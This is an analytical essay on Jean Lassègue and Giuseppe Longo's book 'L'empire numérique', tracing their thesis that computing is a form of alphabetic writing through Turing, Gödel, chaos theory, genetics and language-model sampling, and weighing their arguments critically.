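# Jean Lassègue and Giuseppe Longo's "The Digital Empire": From the Alphabet to AI

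## The authors and their joint work on Turing, 2012 to 2025

*L'empire numérique. De l'alphabet à l'IA* ("The Digital Empire: From the Alphabet to AI") is a book by the philosopher Jean Lassègue and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, published by Presses Universitaires de France in March 2025. It is about the digital (*le numérique* in French), which covers everything people do by encoding things as strings of characters, ultimately 0s and 1s, and computing on them. Lassègue and Longo hold that the digital is above all a form of alphabetic writing, which records speech with a small set of letters that mean nothing by themselves. They place the computer in the history of writing and think its successes have misled many people into believing that minds, organisms and laws are computation.

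The two reached this thesis through the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), whose 1936 paper founded much of the theory of computation. Lassègue took a doctorate in philosophy and joined the CNRS, the French national research organisation, in 1994, according to the speakers' notes of the Council of Europe's *study session justice of the future 27 june 2018* (2018). In *L'actualité de Turing*, Lassègue (1996) was already treating thought, calculation and biological forms together. Inalco's *Génération ou interprétation ?* (2024), the programme of a study day on AI at which both authors spoke, lists his later books on Turing, the philosopher Ernst Cassirer and digital justice. It also gives his post as director of the Centre Georg Simmel at the EHESS, the Paris school of social sciences.

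Longo, who shares in the book's criticism of computation as a world-view, began in mathematical logic and spent decades proving theorems about computation. According to *Giuseppe LONGO*, a profile from the institute for advanced study IEA Nantes, he taught logic and then computer science at the University of Pisa from 1973 to 1990, before moving to the École Normale Supérieure in Paris as a CNRS research director. Urbanomic's *Giuseppe Longo* lists a 1991 book on the mathematics of programming, written with Andrea Asperti, and a 2006 book on the singular place of life in physics, written with Francis Bailly, which reflects his later turn to biology. Longo also founded the journal *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science* and ran it until 2015.

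### Turing machines and rewriting

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows rules. *An evolutionary model with Turing machines* (2007) describes a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and that is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A table of rules lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter for each combination of state and symbol under the head.

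A Turing machine can add two numbers with three states. Suppose the tape reads 110111, which represents 2 and 3 as groups of 1s separated by a 0, and has only 0s on either side. In state A, the head moves right over every 1. When it meets a 0, it writes a 1 there, moves right and enters state B. In state B, it moves right over every 1 until it meets a 0, then steps back one cell and enters state C. In state C, it replaces the 1 under it with a 0 and stops, leaving five 1s on the tape.

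The same sum can be done even more simply, without the head and the tape, by rewriting, which means changing one string of characters into another by fixed written rules. Two rules are enough here. The first replaces "+1" with "1+" wherever it occurs, and the second erases "+" when it stands last.

11+111 → 111+11 → 1111+1 → 11111+ → 11111

A reader who knows arithmetic sees 2 + 3 = 5, but nothing in the procedure refers to a number, and someone who had never seen the sign "+" could carry it out by comparing shapes. Computer programs work the same way. Because the rules are themselves strings of characters, one program can rewrite another, as compilers do when they turn a programmer's text into instructions for a processor.

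All this depends on the symbols being discrete, meaning separate and exactly countable, like letters on a page. Continuous things, like lengths, vary without gaps. A reader can identify the third letter of a word exactly, but measuring a table only places its length within an interval, say between 74.1 and 74.2 centimetres. A better instrument narrows the interval but never reduces it to a single value. Much of what Lassègue and Longo have written together relies on this difference between reading and measuring.

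### "Almost synonymous"

Lassègue and Longo wrote their first joint paper on Turing, *What is Turing's Comparison between Mechanism and Writing Worth?*, for the 2012 Turing centenary conference in Cambridge. Its main subject is an aside in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the article that introduced what people now call the Turing test. In that article, Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and added in brackets that mechanism and writing are "almost synonymous".

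Mechanism, as Lassègue and Longo read Turing, is both a branch of physics and an ideal for the natural sciences, a world in which each state determines the next, whereas writing is a technique for recording things. The two can be compared because Turing changed the idea of a machine in 1936. His machine checks and replaces sequences of letters, and any physical work it does is irrelevant to the result. Lassègue and Longo conclude that computability, the theory of what such procedures can and cannot achieve, grew out of alphabetic writing. This helps explain why computers repeat themselves exactly, as a copied text does, and why they don't need to understand what their symbols mean. It also helps explain why a program stays the same when the hardware changes, much as a sentence does when the ink changes.

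*Actualité de Turing* (Longo and Lassègue 2020), an article for the journal *Intellectica*, stresses that mechanism and writing are only "almost" synonymous. They would be fully synonymous if unpredictability could be removed from physics, and Turing knew that it cannot be. In the same 1950 article, he observed that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre could determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He added that discrete-state machines, his name for digital computers, are free of this effect by design.

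The logistic function shows how a system can be deterministic and still unpredictable. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), and when it is applied repeatedly, each value fully determines the next. If two runs start from values that differ only at the fifteenth decimal place, the difference roughly doubles at each step, on average. Fifty doublings multiply it by about 10¹⁵, so after some fifty steps the two runs are unrelated. A computer that starts from the same digits will give the same run every time. But the starting state of a physical process that obeyed the same law could only be measured to within an interval, and differences inside that interval would soon decide the outcome. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré found this sensitivity to starting values in the equations of planetary motion in the late nineteenth century.

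The mathematics is sound, but it limits little beyond exact, long-range prediction. Longo and Lassègue accept that equations can show what kind of behaviour to expect, and weather forecasts are useful for days. It is more doubtful that Turing meant any of this by "almost". He was discussing how much of a learning machine's behaviour to build in and how much to write into it later, and he may have meant only that wiring and program are interchangeable for this purpose. The argument about measurement doesn't depend on what he meant. Other scholars share Longo and Lassègue's interest in writing. In *From Wax Tablet to Turing Machine*, Cappuccio remarks on how often cognitive science refers to writing systems, and finds much the same in older theories of mind.

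### Turing in three phases

The 2020 article appeared in a special issue on Turing that Lassègue edited with Michel De Glas. In their introduction, *Turing, from the Paradigm of Formal Writing...*, De Glas and Lassègue (2020) presented computation as a new stage in the long history of writing. Lassègue had earlier divided Turing's career into two phases, the first concerned with the calculating mind and the second with the chemistry of living form. Longo took up this division in *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*. In the 2020 article, Lassègue and Longo distinguish three phases and say that in each of them Turing put himself in the place of the thing he studied.

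In his 1936 paper, Turing imagined himself as a machine. The paper's "computer" is a person with a pencil and squared paper, who acts at each moment only on the symbols in view and on a present state of mind. The German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to make mathematical deduction wholly formal, and so in principle mechanical. Turing took this hope literally and showed where it fails. The rules of any machine are a finite text, so one can list all the machines that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. No machine on the list prints the sequence whose first digit differs from the first machine's first digit, whose second digit differs from the second machine's second digit, and so on.

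Other logicians had meanwhile defined computation in very different terms, among them Alonzo Church, whose lambda-calculus became one of Longo's fields. All the definitions cover the same functions. Longo and Lassègue see this as a fact about systems of writing and rewriting, and writing is a human invention. Many others take it as a sign that Turing had found something absolute about the world. The agreement is compatible with either view, since every definition describes the manipulation of symbols. A physical process that no such system could reproduce would decide the matter, as would a good reason to think there is none.

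The phase of being a woman, a man or a machine belongs to Turing's 1950 article. In its imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell a man from a woman, and later a machine from a human being. Longo and Lassègue find two incompatible theses in the article, which is usually read as a plea for artificial intelligence. One is that a discrete model can describe the mind, and the other is that it cannot. For the second they point to Turing's statement that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". Turing did write this, but he raised it as an objection and answered in the next lines that an interrogator limited to typed questions could not exploit the difference. It is coherent to hold that the brain is continuous and that a discrete machine may still match human conversation.

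Their other argument about the game is weaker. They say that the reader's position is contradictory, because imagining the game requires sharing the interrogator's confusion about the players' sex while still telling the players apart. But theatre audiences routinely do something similar when they know who is behind a mask and watch a character who doesn't. Lassègue and Longo also see the game as a form of camouflage for a homosexual man in a hostile society, which may be true but can't be tested.

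The phase of being a biological form matters most to them. In "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis" (1952) Turing asked how an embryo that starts out nearly uniform acquires a pattern. In modern notation his answer has this form:

∂u/∂t = f(u, v) + Dᵤ∇²u

∂v/∂t = g(u, v) + Dᵥ∇²v

Here u and v are the concentrations of two chemicals, f and g describe how they react, and the last terms describe how fast each spreads. Suppose that u promotes the production of both chemicals, v suppresses u, and v spreads faster. An even mixture can then be in equilibrium but unstable. Where there happens to be slightly more u, it builds up further, while the v it produces spreads outward and suppresses u in the surroundings, so spots or stripes form. At about the same time, the Soviet chemist Boris Belousov was observing a reaction that formed patterns spontaneously, though few believed his report until Anatol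 Zhabotinsky's experiments in the 1960s.

Longo and Lassègue see the model in Turing's 1952 paper as the reverse of a computer. It has no program and no written description of the final pattern. A fluctuation too small to measure sets it off, whereas a digital machine must suppress such fluctuations to work. Turing, who had separated software from hardware, was now describing hardware alone. Longo and Lassègue accuse those who call the universe or the genome a program of appropriating his legacy. They also recall a biologist who was using the 1952 paper and asked one of them whether the name Alan Turing meant anything to him.

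Turing's model produces pattern without a program, so some patterns need none. How much of a real embryo depends on something more like instructions remains open. Turing offered the model as a mechanism by which genes "may determine the anatomical structure", and in it the genes act through the rates at which they supply enzymes. The claim that he rejected genetic programs altogether is an inference from a conversation reported by his friend Robin Gandy and from the biologists Turing chose to cite. Lassègue and Longo admit that what he was arguing against is a matter of conjecture.

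Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same paper. *Turing Patterns with Turing Machines* (2012) connects the patterns to universal computation, the ability of one machine to run any program, and suggests that Turing might have seen his machine's tape in DNA if he had known its role. The double helix was discovered a year after Turing's paper, so neither side can settle what he would have thought. *Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?* (Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif, 2024) finds mechanist and non-mechanist elements throughout his work. That supports Lassègue and Longo against anyone who sees Turing as a prophet of universal computation, but it fits less well with a clear division of his thought into successive phases. Turing was still defending the idea of thinking machines on BBC radio in 1951 and 1952, while he worked on morphogenesis.

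### From the draft to the book

Lassègue and Longo write in the introduction that the book grew out of this companionship with Turing. An early draft circulated as *L'alphabet de l'esprit. Critique de la raison numérique* ("The Alphabet of the Mind: Critique of Digital Reason"), and in it they explained the title. They argued that people project the computer into the mind, as though the mind had always been a computer. People forget, they wrote, that the digital came out of a long collective history of written signs, an idea they credited to the historian Clarisse Herrenschmidt. The word *esprit* also alluded to Hegel, for whom spirit unfolds in shared history. The 2024 study-day programme still listed the book under that title in one place, and in another listed it as forthcoming in January 2025.

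The published text keeps the draft's seven chapters and much of its introduction, but gives more attention to computers. A new passage in the introduction presents rewriting as the basic fact about computers and extends this claim to deep learning, the training of layered networks on large amounts of data. Lassègue and Longo grant that such methods borrow from continuous mathematics, but argue that everything in them must finally become strings of 0s and 1s. They also added sections on the Korean alphabet and on digital commons, the resources that users hold and maintain together.

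Three concepts carry the whole: writing, calculation and the machine. The chapters fall into four movements.

| Movement | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Critique of the ideology around artificial intelligence | 1. Deconstructing the implicit ideology of the digital world |
| Writing and its relation to space | 2. What is meant by "Greek writing"? 3. The crisis of space |
| The machine, from the Renaissance to neural networks | 4. Mechanisms 5. The new artificial intelligence |
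| The digital within the human world | 6. The anti-democratic tendencies of digitisation 7. Rebuilding a (new) human world with the digital |

Lassègue and Longo call their approach critical in the sense of Immanuel Kant, who asked what must already be in place for experience or knowledge to be possible. Kant looked for these conditions in the faculties of any thinking subject, while Lassègue and Longo look for them in history and society. They ask which scripts, institutions and habits of calculation had to exist before anyone could take a string of 0s and 1s for a thought. They depart from Kant because he considered space and time the forms of all experience, and they argue that digital writing does not depend on space and time.

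This kind of criticism is neither for nor against technology. Lassègue and Longo wrote the book remotely on a shared server and say they could not have written it otherwise. They praise online libraries and computer-aided medical diagnosis, and note that mechanisation helped to make slavery illegitimate. They also grant that people in countries with corrupt or failing courts may have good reason to welcome digital justice. But they are not neutral about the claims people make for digital tools. A body of knowledge becomes a science, they write, only when it assesses its own limits, and they call digital knowledge that fails to do so the ideology of the digital. Turing's 1936 paper met that standard, because it gave computing its founding concept while proving that there are things no machine can compute.

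## From the Greek alphabet to the computer

Lassègue and Longo take the starting point of their history from Herrenschmidt's *Les trois écritures* (2007), which treats computing as the latest stage in the history of writing. In their draft, *L'alphabet de l'esprit*, they wrote that this history spans fifty-three centuries, which places its start at about 3300 BCE, Herrenschmidt's date for the first written signs in Mesopotamia. They called its alphabetic stage crucial.

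Those signs were numerals. In her chapter of *Regards croisés sur l'internet* (Desbois, Guichard and colleagues, 2011), Herrenschmidt describes how people in the Middle East counted goods with small pieces of clay for thousands of years before anyone wrote. In the fourth millennium BCE they began to seal the pieces inside hollow clay balls, so that someone who suspected a short delivery could break the ball and compare the pieces with the goods. Later they also pressed marks into the surface, such as three notches for three clay rods inside. The marks made the contents unnecessary, and a solid tablet replaced the ball. Signs for words came afterwards, and many became signs for syllables. The Sumerian word *me*, meaning a divine power or rite, had a sign of two strokes, which scribes could then use wherever the syllable "me" occurred.

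Herrenschmidt distinguishes three kinds of writing: the writing of languages and numbers, the writing of numbers on coins, which began in the late seventh century BCE in what is now western Turkey, and the code of computers, which she traces to Turing's machine of 1936. She treats the alphabet as a development within the first and oldest kind. Lassègue and Longo give it a much larger role. In *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World*, Longo (2017) describes modern computers as the latest advance on an invention that cut the continuous flow of speech into meaningless letters. He cites Herrenschmidt and dates this invention to some 5,000 years ago in Mesopotamia, but she places the origin of writing in general there, not the origin of the alphabet. Her earliest alphabet comes from Egypt or Sinai and dates from about the eighteenth century BCE. The difference matters because Mesopotamian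 scribes had by then been writing and calculating for well over a thousand years.

### Reading without understanding

A consonantal alphabet records mainly consonants, and the reader supplies the vowels. In Arabic, the letters k-t-b can stand for *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"). According to the usual explanation, which Duhoux reviews, this works well for Semitic languages because their consonants carry the basic meaning of a word, while the vowels mostly mark its function. But a reader has to know the language and follow the meaning of a sentence to pronounce it. *La notation des voyelles* illustrates this with parallel Greek and Phoenician texts, of which only the Greek can be read aloud by someone who doesn't understand the words.

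The Greeks adopted the Phoenician letters around the eighth century BCE and used some of the consonant letters they didn't need to write vowels. *Aleph*, which stood for a catch in the throat, became *alpha*. Greek speakers had previously written with syllabaries, in which each sign stands for a syllable. Duhoux (2021), in *Notation des traits distinctifs ou non distinctifs et principe d'imperfection*, gives the example of *anthrōpos*, "human being". The Cypriot syllabary spells it a-to-ro-po-se, and the older Linear B spells an earlier form of it a-to-ro-qo. Both leave out the *n*, while the alphabet has a letter for it.

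Lassègue and Longo speak of the graphic completeness of Greek phonology, meaning that the letters cover the sounds of the language. Herrenschmidt also calls the Greek alphabet "complete" but notes that it has no signs for accents or for the length of every vowel. No alphabet stays close to complete for long. Amacker, writing on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, notes that alphabets rarely meet the ideal of one character for each sound, though a new alphabet usually fits its language well. English has moved far from this ideal. In *The form of language*, Lussu (2022) counts twelve vowels for five letters and points to the different sounds of "a" in *cat*, *able* and *all*.

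Someone who turns letters into sounds by fixed rules is following a procedure that doesn't depend on meaning, and this links the alphabet to automation. Longo's 2017 article presents the computer as a continuation of this, in which the letters no longer stay where a writer has put them. Cappuccio compares someone reading "aaaaa", who repeats one action five times, to the head of a Turing machine, which responds in the same way each time it reads the same symbol in the same state.

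This similarity is real, but it covers only half of what a computer does. Reading aloud turns marks into sounds, whereas a program turns marks into other marks, and an alphabet has no rules for turning one set of marks into another. Spelling conventions determine which strings are words, but not how to get from one string to the next.

In the same discussion of automation, Lassègue and Longo compare the Greek alphabet with the Korean, which also records both consonants and vowels but didn't grow out of a long series of borrowings. King Sejong had it designed for a language that Koreans had until then written with Chinese characters, and he published it in 1446. Its letters are less arbitrary than Greek ones. The letter for *n*, ㄴ, shows the tongue touching the ridge behind the teeth, and added strokes turn it into the related sounds ㄷ (*t*) and ㅌ (a *t* with a puff of air). Writers group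 the letters into blocks, one for each syllable, so that *h*, *a* and *n* form 한. A complete record of speech can therefore use letters with internal structure and arrange them in blocks instead of a single line. Koreans also used such a record for centuries without developing a theory of computation, so having one can be at most one of several conditions for developing that theory.

### From painted space to formal deduction

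For two thousand years, geometry was the model of certain knowledge, and its proofs referred to figures in space. The book traces the role of space from Renaissance painting to the point where mathematicians no longer needed it to give their deductions meaning.

In the fifteenth century, painters learned rules for projecting a scene onto a flat surface. If a point lies x to the side of the painter's eye, y above it and z in front of it, and the picture stands at distance d, the point appears on the picture at (dx/z, dy/z). Suppose two parallel lines run along a floor, each one metre to the side of the painter and 1.5 metres below the eye, and the picture is one metre away. Two metres from the painter, the lines appear half a metre to either side of the picture's centre. At ten metres they appear ten centimetres to either side, and as the distance grows they approach a single vanishing point.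 A finite picture can therefore show an endless floor, with everything placed in the same space.

Lassègue and Longo describe this invention of space as translating a theological notion into painting. Longo had argued something similar in earlier essays on mathematical infinity. Medieval theologians had attributed infinity to God, and painters now gave it a definite place on a panel. Optics and surveying also contributed to perspective, so theology can only be part of the explanation.

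Until the nineteenth century, Euclid's geometry seemed to be the only possible description of space. One of his postulates amounts to saying that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai worked out a geometry with many such parallels, and in 1854 Bernhard Riemann described a whole family of curved spaces. On a sphere, for example, the equator and two lines of longitude that meet at a right angle at the pole form a triangle with three right angles. Its angles add up to 270 degrees, whereas those of a triangle in Euclid's geometry always add up to 180.

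Longo draws on a distinction that Riemann made in the same work. On a chessboard one can measure distance by counting squares, because the board has a built-in unit. A continuous surface has no smallest step, so its measure must come from outside, and Riemann suggested looking for it in the forces that act on the surface. Einstein's theory of gravity later connected the geometry of space with matter in this way. Longo concludes that continuous geometry leads back to physical causes, which a description of the world in discrete units leaves out.

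Once mathematicians had several geometries that were equally free of contradiction, they could no longer use a drawing to decide which axioms to accept. In 1899 Hilbert published axioms for geometry in which words such as "point" and "line" mean only what the axioms require. He is said to have remarked that one could just as well say tables, chairs and beer mugs. A proof then has to hold because of the form of its sentences. To show that the axioms don't contradict one another, Hilbert interpreted points as pairs of numbers, which left the question of whether arithmetic is free of contradiction. This didn't harm geometry, and physicists still use Riemann's spaces, but mathematicians now looked for certainty in formal proof and consistency instead of in drawings.

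### Gödel's numbers

Strings of characters have only one dimension, but they can represent discrete things of any dimension. A plus sign on a three-by-three grid has the rows 010, 111 and 010, so it can be written as 010111010. Continuous figures can't be converted in this way, because no pairing of the points of a line with those of a plane keeps neighbouring points together in both directions. Longo argues that computing owes much of its power to this independence from dimension, and that it makes computing a misleading model for organisms, which can live only in three dimensions. The string loses less of the grid's spatial structure than he suggests, since a program given the width of the grid can find the square below any other by moving three places along the string. But someone has to supply the width, because the string alone doesn't contain it.

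In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel turned whole formulas into single numbers. His method gives each sign a number and uses these numbers as exponents of the prime numbers 2, 3, 5 and so on, in order. If "0" is 1 and "=" is 2, the formula 0=0 becomes

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.

The order of the signs matters, so the meaningless string 00= becomes 2¹ × 3¹ × 5² = 150. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, so one can also recover a formula from its number. For example, 90 = 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, and the exponents 1, 2, 1 give the formula 0=0. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method turns it into a number by using the codes of the formulas as exponents.

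Statements about formulas become statements about numbers. "This formula begins with 0" means that its code is divisible by 2 but not by 4. "This list of formulas is a proof" becomes a much longer statement of the same kind. Arithmetic can therefore serve as its own metalanguage, a language for talking about a language. Gödel used this to construct a true formula that cannot be proved by the rules of his system. Five years later Turing gave each of his machines a number too, so that one machine could read the description of another and imitate it.

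Lassègue and Longo call writing and calculation inseparable in the digital, and in their history coding brings the two together. The idea is old. In a passage from after 1690 that the book uses as an epigraph, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reasoned that if letters can express all human knowledge, one can calculate the number of truths people can know. With 24 letters there are 24³ = 13,824 strings of three letters, and the number of possible books of a given length is likewise finite. Gödel's numbers differ from such a count because one can calculate with them in place of the sentences they encode.

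### Movement, signs and marks

The book divides machines into machines of movement, machines of signs and machines of marks. A mill or a clock is a machine of movement because its purpose lies in what its parts physically do. Machines of marks rewrite marks, so what the marks stand for doesn't affect how the machines operate.

A sign, unlike a mark, stands for something to the person who uses it. Blaise Pascal's adding machine of 1642 is a reasonable example of an intermediate kind of machine. Its wheels turn, but their positions represent digits, and the gears carry a 1 when a wheel passes from 9 to 0. The rule of addition is built into the metal, so the machine cannot do a different task. The German cipher machines of the Second World War were similar. Longo and Lassègue count the one Turing worked against among the traditional devices of wheels and levers, although it turned letters into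 letters. In a machine of marks, the rules are written down, and a user can replace them without changing the hardware.

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp, since every computer is also a machine of movement. Longo points out that its 0s and 1s are two stable states of continuously varying electric currents. The classification is most useful for describing how a machine's task depends on its physical build. It doesn't depend on the alphabet, because a machine of marks can work with any marks it can distinguish.

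### Is computing alphabetic?

Numerals are the greatest difficulty for the thesis. Turing's 1936 paper was about computable numbers, and *Un énoncé et un texte inaugural* (2011) stresses that he took a notation for them for granted. He wrote the real numbers between 0 and 1 as endless sequences of digits, which is one reason his tape has no end on the right. That notation has its own history. Digits whose value depends on their position came from India by way of the Arab world, and the mathematician Fibonacci made them known in Europe in the thirteenth century.

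Herrenschmidt herself keeps the two lineages apart. The makers of the first coins punched marks into them to show the standard of weight, such as a rectangle between two squares for 14.3 grams, although, as she notes, they could have used Greek letters. She also suggests that the geometric figures on later coins represent numbers and their ratios, but this is a guess, and she admits that it doesn't fit all of them. The clay balls and the punched coins are enough to show that people recorded quantities without recording speech. In *Vivere per contarla*, Masi (2024) goes further and treats calculation as the main cognitive function of writing. People can recognise about three objects at a glance, and beyond that they need symbols to keep count. Unlike the alphabet, arithmetic also has rules for turning one string into another, such as the rule for carrying a 1.

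Such rules did not require an alphabet either. Three notches on a clay ball already meant three, although Cappuccio claims that repeating a sign meant something different to readers of cuneiform, the script of Mesopotamia, and that formal logic was unimaginable in a script of that kind. Some two thousand years ago, Chinese mathematicians solved systems of linear equations by moving counting rods on a board according to fixed procedures. In India, probably in the fifth or fourth century BCE, the grammarian Pāṇini described Sanskrit with nearly four thousand rules, many of which replace one element with another in a given context. Scholars disagree about whether he used writing.

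In 1936, Turing observed that Europeans treat a word as a single symbol, and he described Chinese as attempting to have an unlimited supply of symbols. He required a finite supply, because among infinitely many symbols some would be too alike to tell apart. Several thousand characters would meet this condition as well as two dozen letters do, and they were also enough for printing, which began in East Asia.

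The best-known claims for the alphabet concern its effect on thought. The classicist Eric Havelock held that Greek vowels made reading so easy that people could stop memorising and think abstractly, and the anthropologist Jack Goody linked the beginnings of logic to literacy. Fieldwork gives these claims little support. Casajus (2026) found three alphabets in circulation among the Tuareg of the Sahara, yet their rich and complex poetry and tales were entirely oral. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local syllabic script outside school. Their 1981 study found that literacy in this script improved particular skills but had no general effect on reasoning. Goody later criticised European accounts of history for taking credit from the rest of the world. These findings count heavily against Cappuccio, who derives Western rationality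 from the alphabet. They count less against Lassègue and Longo, who can describe computing as a form of writing without claiming that the alphabet made anyone more logical.

Binary code raises a different problem, because it doesn't record sounds. In ASCII, 01000001 is the number 65 and stands for the letter A. In an image file, the same eight digits can give the brightness of a point. The Chinese character 中 has the number 20013 in Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's scripts, and a computer handles it in the same way as a letter. Klinkenberg describes a dispute between linguists who consider writing a mere transcription of speech and those who consider it a system in its own right. Binary code isn't writing on the first view, and although it may well be writing on the second, nothing makes it alphabetic.

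Some French authors accept the first half of the thesis without the second. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) calls digital technology a new type of writing system, one that is industrial and automatic. A philosopher argues in La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that digital technologies have replaced alphabetic writing as the dominant means of recording.

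Lassègue and Longo could reply that they are concerned with the use of a few meaningless elements, whatever these record. Computer scientists call any finite set of symbols an alphabet, including the set of 0 and 1. Every computer is alphabetic in that sense, but that has nothing to do with Greece. To support the historical claim about Greece, they would need evidence that computing depended on the Greek alphabet in ways it didn't depend on numerals.

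Lassègue and Longo give a better answer in their introduction, where they write that alphabetic writing and numerical calculation are deeply intertwined, but that this is no reason to turn them into an ontology, a doctrine of what the world is made of. They direct the warning at people who conclude that everything is code, from human intelligence to the embryo. It applies equally to their own claim that the digital is above all an alphabetic writing. That claim is safest as a description of how people came to build computers. Their criticism of computing as a world-view doesn't need the stronger claim that computers are alphabetic by nature, because it relies on exact copying and on rules that ignore meaning, and a computer would have both even if its inventors had written in Chinese.

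## From "everything is computation" to language models

Lassègue and Longo begin the book with two ways of doing mathematics, which they name after Pythagoras and Euclid. The Pythagoreans, a Greek school of the sixth to fourth centuries BCE, held that everything consists of whole numbers. They had good reason to think so, since halving a string raises its note by exactly an octave. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. If it were a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then p² = 2q², so p would be even, say 2r. Then q² = 2r², so q would be even too, and the fraction would not be in lowest terms. Yet anyone can draw the diagonal, and Euclid's geometry can handle it because it works directly with lines and areas, without turning them into numbers.

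Lassègue and Longo see a revival of Pythagoreanism in the slogans "everything is code" and "everything is computation". In the title of Disintegrator's podcast interview with Longo, *Imperative Pythagoreanism* (2025), "imperative" alludes to the commands that make up a program. One of Longo's targets is the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who, as Longo reads him, regards the universe as a big Turing machine. On that view, apples fall because a program makes them fall, as they do on a screen. Longo replies that quantum physics found discrete energy levels in atoms but kept space and time continuous. He adds that entanglement, a correlation between distant particles, is incompatible with a space of separate little boxes. This last claim goes too far, because physicists routinely describe entangled particles on a discrete grid, and nobody knows whether space has a smallest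 step. The charge of Pythagoreanism fits people who claim to know that it does, but not the many scientists who treat a simulation as a tool.

### Intervals and exact values

Longo's main argument against computation as a picture of nature contrasts exact reading with approximate measurement. In *Quantifying the World and Its Webs* (2019), he writes that a measurement in physics "is always an interval". The theory of computation came out of logic and arithmetic, and Longo says in *Incomputability in Physics and Biology* that measurement played no part in it.

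The logistic function, x → 4x(1 − x), shows how quickly a realistic measurement error spoils a prediction. If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, an error of one millionth, their values after ten steps are 0.0434 and 0.0430. After fifteen steps they are 0.177 and 0.151, and after twenty they are 0.942 and 0.033, so the first run no longer helps to predict the second.

A change of variable explains why the error doubles at each step on average. If we write x as sin²(πt), each step doubles t, because 4 sin²a cos²a = sin²(2a). Only the fractional part of t matters. Doubling moves every binary digit of t one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point drops out. A measurement accurate to one millionth gives about twenty binary digits, since 2²⁰ is about a million, so twenty steps remove nearly all the information in it.

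A program repeats its run exactly, including the rounding errors that carry it far from the true sequence after about fifty steps. Longo takes this as a sign of how much computation differs from a physical process.

However, only the individual path is unpredictable. From almost any starting point, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run, as a computer can easily confirm. Likewise, a simulation of someone's brain would soon drift away from the original, but so would the same brain after a small disturbance, such as one more sip of coffee. The measurement argument rules out a copy that stays in step with a particular brain, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't do the kinds of things that brains do.

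### A program in DNA

In 1965 the molecular biologist François Jacob said at the Collège de France that heredity uses an alphabet, not ideograms like Chinese. In 1992 Walter Gilbert, another molecular biologist, expected that people would one day put their DNA sequence on a compact disc and say "Here is a human being". Longo objects that these biologists borrowed the word "program" without the properties that make it precise. A program can run on any suitable hardware. Turing's admirers in Manchester built a working toy Turing machine from Lego in 2012, but nobody could transfer the "information" in DNA to Lego and grow an embryo from it.

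Longo also objects that rewriting requires symbols that either match or don't, and molecules are less exact. Jacques Monod pictured the molecules of a cell as keys and locks, but large molecules jostle and stick loosely to many others, so whether two of them bind depends on probability and their surroundings. Longo cites a 2002 experiment in which Michael Elowitz and colleagues gave bacteria two fluorescent genes under identical control. If the cells had followed exact instructions, both genes would have been equally active in each cell, but often they weren't. The DNA sequence is discrete, and cells copy it with very few errors, much as a computer stores 0.3. But development also depends on concentrations and collisions, which are more like a measured quantity.

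"Code" is still the right word for one part of the process. Three successive bases of DNA form a triplet, and the 64 possible triplets specify the twenty standard amino acids and the stop signals. In 2010 Craig Venter's team assembled a bacterial genome of about a million bases from a sequence in a computer file and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants took on the characteristics of the species whose sequence was in the file. A genome can therefore be stored as text and rebuilt from it, which is hard to reconcile with Longo's insistence that living things are inseparable from their matter. But he is right to the extent that the genome needed a living cell before it could do anything.

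Longo blames the program metaphor for decades of misdirected cancer research, because it encouraged biologists to see cancer as corrupted instructions in a single cell. He has good evidence that mutations alone do not explain cancer. In ageing skin with heavy sun exposure, over a quarter of the cells carry cancer-causing mutations, yet the skin works normally. But he also endorses the view that half a century of genetic research had produced no plausible gene-based therapy, which was too harsh even in 2017. Imatinib, approved in 2001, blocks a protein produced by two fused genes in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The disease was usually fatal before the drug, and most patients can now live with it.

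### Emergence and novelty

Before physicists calculate how a system will behave, they fix the list of states it could be in. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution has no such list. Stuart Kauffman often uses the example of the swim bladder, which helps fish to float. Once it existed, worms or bacteria could evolve to live inside it, and no list of earlier life would have included that way of living. Longo calls this the production of novelty and contrasts it with emergence, in which unpredictable patterns appear among elements and rules that are already given. A hurricane is emergent in this sense, since its shape surprises forecasters though its air and water behave as they always do.

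Longo (2025), in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, puts language models on the side of the hurricane. He describes a model as a probability distribution over sequences of words:

P(W₁, …, Wₙ) = P(W₁) × P(W₂ | W₁) × … × P(Wₙ | W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given the words before it. After "Marie's favourite dish is", the word "pizza" is more probable than "wood". A model that always chose the most probable word would give the same answer every time, so developers add randomness. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for pizza, 30% for pasta, 15% for soup and 5% for wood. Top-K sampling with K = 2 chooses only between the two most probable words, pizza and pasta, and picks pizza five times in eight. Top-P sampling with a threshold of 90% adds words in order of probability until their total passes 90%, so it chooses among pizza, pasta and soup.

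Longo thinks the companies added randomness to make their machines look creative, but there was also a practical reason. Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling in 2019 because models that always chose the most likely continuation produced dull, repetitive text.

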